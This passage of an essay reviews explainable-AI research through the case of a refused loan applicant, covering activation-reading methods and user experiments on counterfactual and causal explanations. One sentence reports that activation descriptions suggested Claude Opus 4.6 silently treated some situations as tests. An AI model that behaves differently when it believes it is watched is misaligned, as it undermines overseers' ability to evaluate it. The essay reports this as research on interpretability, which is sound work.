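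Model updates can make it impossible to check an explanation later. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 75% of the time, against 39% in Anthropic's study, but could not determine how much of the gap came from more explicit hints, a more lenient judge or changes to the model on the service he used. Similarly, an auditor who repeats a check months later and gets a different result may not know whether the explanation was false or the model has changed. A tamper-proof log can show which version refused an applicant, but the auditor cannot test that version if the supplier has retired it. A lender that wants its decisions to remain checkable can use a model whose weights it can store, or run the checks on the day of the decision and keep the results.

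### Looking inside the model

An auditor with deeper access can also look for reasons a model never wrote down by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed signs that the model took some situations for tests without writing so, but they also contained invented details. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They prefer to change the activation and see how the output changes, as in an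 earlier experiment where researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and got Sacramento instead of Austin. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to know. Their improvements to the method helped with most other tasks but not with this one. They also cite a finding that several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effect of changes to a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. Inspecting activations can suggest a hidden reason worth testing, but to find out whether debt changed the decision, an auditor still has to change the debt and run the model again.

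## Experiments on what explanations do for the people who receive them

Rerunning a model can show that an explanation is true, but researchers have to test the explanation on people to learn whether it helps them. They have seldom done so. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review that found user tests in only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations.

The tests variously measure whether an explanation improves a person's understanding of the system, her trust in it or her ability to contest its decisions. The loan applicant understands the model if she can predict what it will do in other cases, for example that someone with 4,000 less debt would have got the loan. She trusts it if she believes the lender's scores are reliable. To contest the refusal, she has to notice that something is wrong and have grounds for saying so, such as finding that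 the lender has the wrong figure for her debts. A courteous letter might raise her trust without alerting her to that error.

### An app for drivers

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations, using a simulated app called SafeLimit that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five facts: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking session, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty.

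The researchers recruited 127 paid volunteers, aged 18 to 74, through the online platform Prolific. In the training round, each volunteer judged whether 40 invented people were over or under the limit. After every answer the volunteer saw the app's decision, with a sentence that depended on the group:

- The counterfactual group (41 people) read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
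- The causal group (43 people) read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- The control group (43 people) read only that John was over the limit.

In the test round, the volunteers judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations. They also rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app, on two scales of eight statements, each scored from 1 to 5. The table gives the average results, with accuracy calculated over both rounds.

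| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the invented people were over the limit, so a volunteer who always gave the same answer would have scored 50%. The counterfactual group did better than the control group, but by fewer than two correct answers in 40. The causal group scored between the two and did not differ reliably from either. The counterfactual group's gain is modest given that each counterfactual contained extra information, since a volunteer who read that John would have passed with 3 units had in effect seen two cases instead of one.

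The counterfactual group gave clearly higher ratings for satisfaction and trust than the causal group, although it had learned hardly any more about the app. Warren and colleagues worry that some explanations make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it. They describe an earlier experiment with a simulated insulin app, in which people who received rules contrasting one recommendation with another thought they understood the app better. But they predicted its advice no better than a control group did, and tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

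### A sentence without a reason

The SafeLimit study gives some evidence against the idea that people are content with any reason, whatever it contains. People in its control group never received a reason, but they rated their "explanations" slightly higher than the causal group did, and not reliably lower than the counterfactual group did. If merely receiving a reason raised trust, the causal group should have been more trusting than the control group, and it wasn't.

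However, the causal sentences may have been unusually weak. The volunteers could already see in a table that John had drunk 4 units, so the sentence only pointed them to that number. A better control, which the study lacked, would be a group given a placebo explanation that is worded like a reason but has no content, such as "John is over the limit because the app found that his level was too high". Researchers could then measure the effect of the word "because" by comparing the placebo with the bare decision, and the effect of naming a cause by comparing it with the causal sentence.

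Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two more experiments, with 136 and 211 participants. The overall finding is again that counterfactuals improve understanding, do slightly better than causal explanations, and are what people prefer.

The type of fact made a larger difference than the type of explanation. In every group, volunteers made better predictions when they had to consider gender or a full stomach, which have two possible values, than when they had to consider weight or drinking time, which have dozens. Their accuracy also rose between the training and test rounds for the two-valued facts but not for the others. The thesis therefore proposes a method for writing counterfactuals in terms of categories. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand that their credit score must go from bad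 to good than from 3.4 to 4.6. However, the experiments measured prediction, and advice that is easy to learn from can still be too vague to act on. The loan applicant might well remember "bring your debts down from high to moderate" more easily, but she would not know that she had to pay off 4,000.

### Subjects people know and subjects they don't

Most adults have some idea of how alcohol affects them, but far fewer know how a lender weighs years at an address. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) tested whether this familiarity matters by giving some people SafeLimit and others an invented app called ChemSafe, which judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Both apps used the same numbers under different labels. For example, body weight in SafeLimit became an exposure limit in ChemSafe, and units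 of alcohol became pH.

Celar and Byrne ran four experiments, each with 173 to 186 people. Participants read 16 of an app's decisions with counterfactual or causal explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then worked through 16 new cases on their own. In two experiments they predicted the app's decision, and in the other two they said whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. The researchers also varied whether the app was right. To make it wrong, they reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less might put someone over the limit.

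| Share of answers that matched the app | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a correct app | 66% | 56% |
| Own decisions after a correct app | 63% | 57% |
| Predicting a wrong app | 42% | 52% |
| Own decisions after a wrong app | 43% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned little about chemicals from either version. The people judging alcohol disagreed with the app that gave wrong answers more often than they agreed with it, even when asked to predict its answers. They apparently relied on what they already knew about alcohol, while the chemicals group had no such knowledge. They also rated the app's explanations as less helpful than the chemicals group rated theirs. ChemSafe is fictional, so none of its decisions is really right or wrong, but the comparison shows how much detecting a bad explanation depends on the reader.

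A refused borrower is in both positions. If the lender wrote that a new credit card had counted against her, she would have little idea whether it had. But she knows her own debts, so she would immediately notice a wrong figure in the letter.

Counterfactuals had no general advantage in accuracy. In the first experiment, people rated them as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. When the app was wrong, the type of explanation had no reliable effect on any measure. Counterfactuals led to more accurate answers only when people made their own decisions after seeing a correct app, and only for cases under the limit or safe to handle. In those decisions, causal explanations worked better for cases over the limit or unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome, as in "he would have been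 over the limit if..." or "he was over the limit because...".

If that result carried over to credit, a refused applicant would learn more from a plain cause than from the kind of counterfactual Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. However, the result would not be a safe basis for rewriting credit notices.

It comes from splitting 16 cases into two halves. The counterfactuals described changes in weight, units and time only as "more" or "fewer", whereas the 2017 method would have given a number.

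### Clear models and large mistakes

A lender can show people the whole model instead of explaining single decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people gain from this in four experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

In the first experiment, all participants who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some of these participants saw its formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

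People who saw the glass-box model, a two-fact formula, were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-fact black box, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the predictions than by adjusting them.

The researchers then showed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not see it. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

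In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed it again. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. The effect of the message supports this, since it restored people's attention without changing the model.

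These results do not refute Rudin's case for readable models. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading their own formula and seeing where it would fail, much as doctors found the asthma error in the pneumonia model. A readable model helps someone who is looking for its faults, but it may not help someone judging a single case from a screen full of numbers. A letter refusing a loan might work better if it let the borrower check the lender's figures for her income and debts before showing her the scoring formula. This is only a guess, because nobody in these experiments was contesting a decision.

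### Fewer appeals against a court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults about contesting a court decision, according to ResponseSource's press release of 10 November 2026, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The participants imagined that they had lost a case in which AI had assisted with the decision. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

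On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the average participant was still inclined to appeal.

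The release presents this as good news for courts, but whether it also benefits the people who lost depends on why they were less keen to appeal.

Litigants who received an explanation may have understood the ruling better. Someone who learns that a decision is well founded has less reason to appeal it, and a failed appeal would waste her money and time. A litigant who receives no explanation might also appeal to find out why she lost. If most rulings are correct, better understanding should lead to fewer appeals.

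They may instead have been reassured. The general account of how the AI worked didn't include why this person had lost, yet it produced 86% of the drop that the specific account did. Feeling respected was also the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship, and people can feel respected by a court even when its ruling is wrong. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 61 to 72% figure concerns trust rather than appeals, and a general account could give people a sensible reason to think the ruling was sound.

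I find the reassurance reading slightly better supported.

The general account was the closest thing in the study to a placebo explanation of the ruling, and it worked almost as well as the specific one.

Reassurance has some value. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting litigants contest a decision: to correct errors and to respect their dignity. An explanation that makes a losing party feel respected may serve her dignity, but if it also persuades her to accept a mistaken ruling, the error stays uncorrected.

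### Telling understanding from reassurance

An experiment can separate the two only if it varies whether the decision was correct. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake because it has the wrong figures for their debts. The table uses invented numbers to show how many people would contest their refusals.

| | No explanation | Explanation that helps people judge the refusal | Explanation that reassures them |
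|---|---|---|---|
| 900 correct refusals | 540 | 315 | 360 |
| 100 wrong refusals | 60 | 85 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 400 |

Both explanations reduce the total from 600 to 400, so a researcher who looked only at the bottom row would see no difference between them. But 85 of the 100 wrongly refused people contest the refusal when given the helpful explanation, compared with only 40 when given the reassuring one. The Dublin press release does not mention any variation in whether the ruling was right, and its averages correspond to the bottom row.

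A researcher could fill in the other rows by giving each participant a file on an invented borrower, including what she really owes. Half of the participants would get a refusal based on the correct figure, and the rest would get one based on a wrong figure. Participants would receive no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation. A small payment for a successful challenge and a small charge for a failed one would discourage participants from contesting everything.

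Existing experiments contain parts of this design. Celar and Byrne varied whether the app was right, but asked people to predict or decide, not to object. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included mistaken predictions, but their participants only estimated prices.

Newer work on people who make decisions about others leaves the same gap. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions using an AI's advice, with and without explanations of how fair that advice was. They agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure also counts agreement whether or not the AI was right, so even a large fall would not show whether people had rejected good or bad advice.

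### Volunteers with nothing to lose

The SafeLimit volunteers earned £2.61 for about 28 minutes, and whether John was over the limit had no effect on their lives. In the Dublin study, participants only imagined losing. They could report a strong intention to appeal without paying a lawyer, meeting a deadline or telling their families about the case. Real litigants may appeal more often than volunteers because they are angrier, or less often because they are exhausted.

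Researchers also choose whose answers to count. Warren and colleagues excluded 11 people, nearly all because they had failed checks of attention or memory, and Celar and Byrne excluded 24 from their first experiment for the same reason. This is normal practice and makes the explanations easier to compare. But a lender cannot exclude applicants who skim its letter, so a good explanation may help less in real life than in the experiments.

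The experimental task also differs from a borrower's situation. SafeLimit volunteers saw 40 explanations and could look for a pattern, whereas a refused borrower usually gets one. She wants to know whether her refusal was a mistake and what she could do about it, and she doesn't need to predict the lender's decisions about strangers. None of these experiments followed anyone who tried to correct a file or act on a counterfactual.

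Trust ratings can make a successful explanation look like a failure. The people who understood SCHUFA's published rules and rejected them would probably have reported low trust.

Few studies have examined people with a real decision at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. The evaluations it found covered the systems' operators, and often relied on the operators' own estimates of the time saved.

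A lender could run such a study without refusing anyone on purpose, because it already sends refusal letters and some of them are based on wrong data. It could randomly assign refused applicants to receive a list of reasons, a counterfactual, or a counterfactual with the figures it used about them. Independent checkers would then review a sample of the files for mistaken refusals, including those that nobody had contested. The lender could compare how many of these mistakes the applicants in each group had caught and, a year later, how many of the correctly refused applicants had followed the advice and got a loan.
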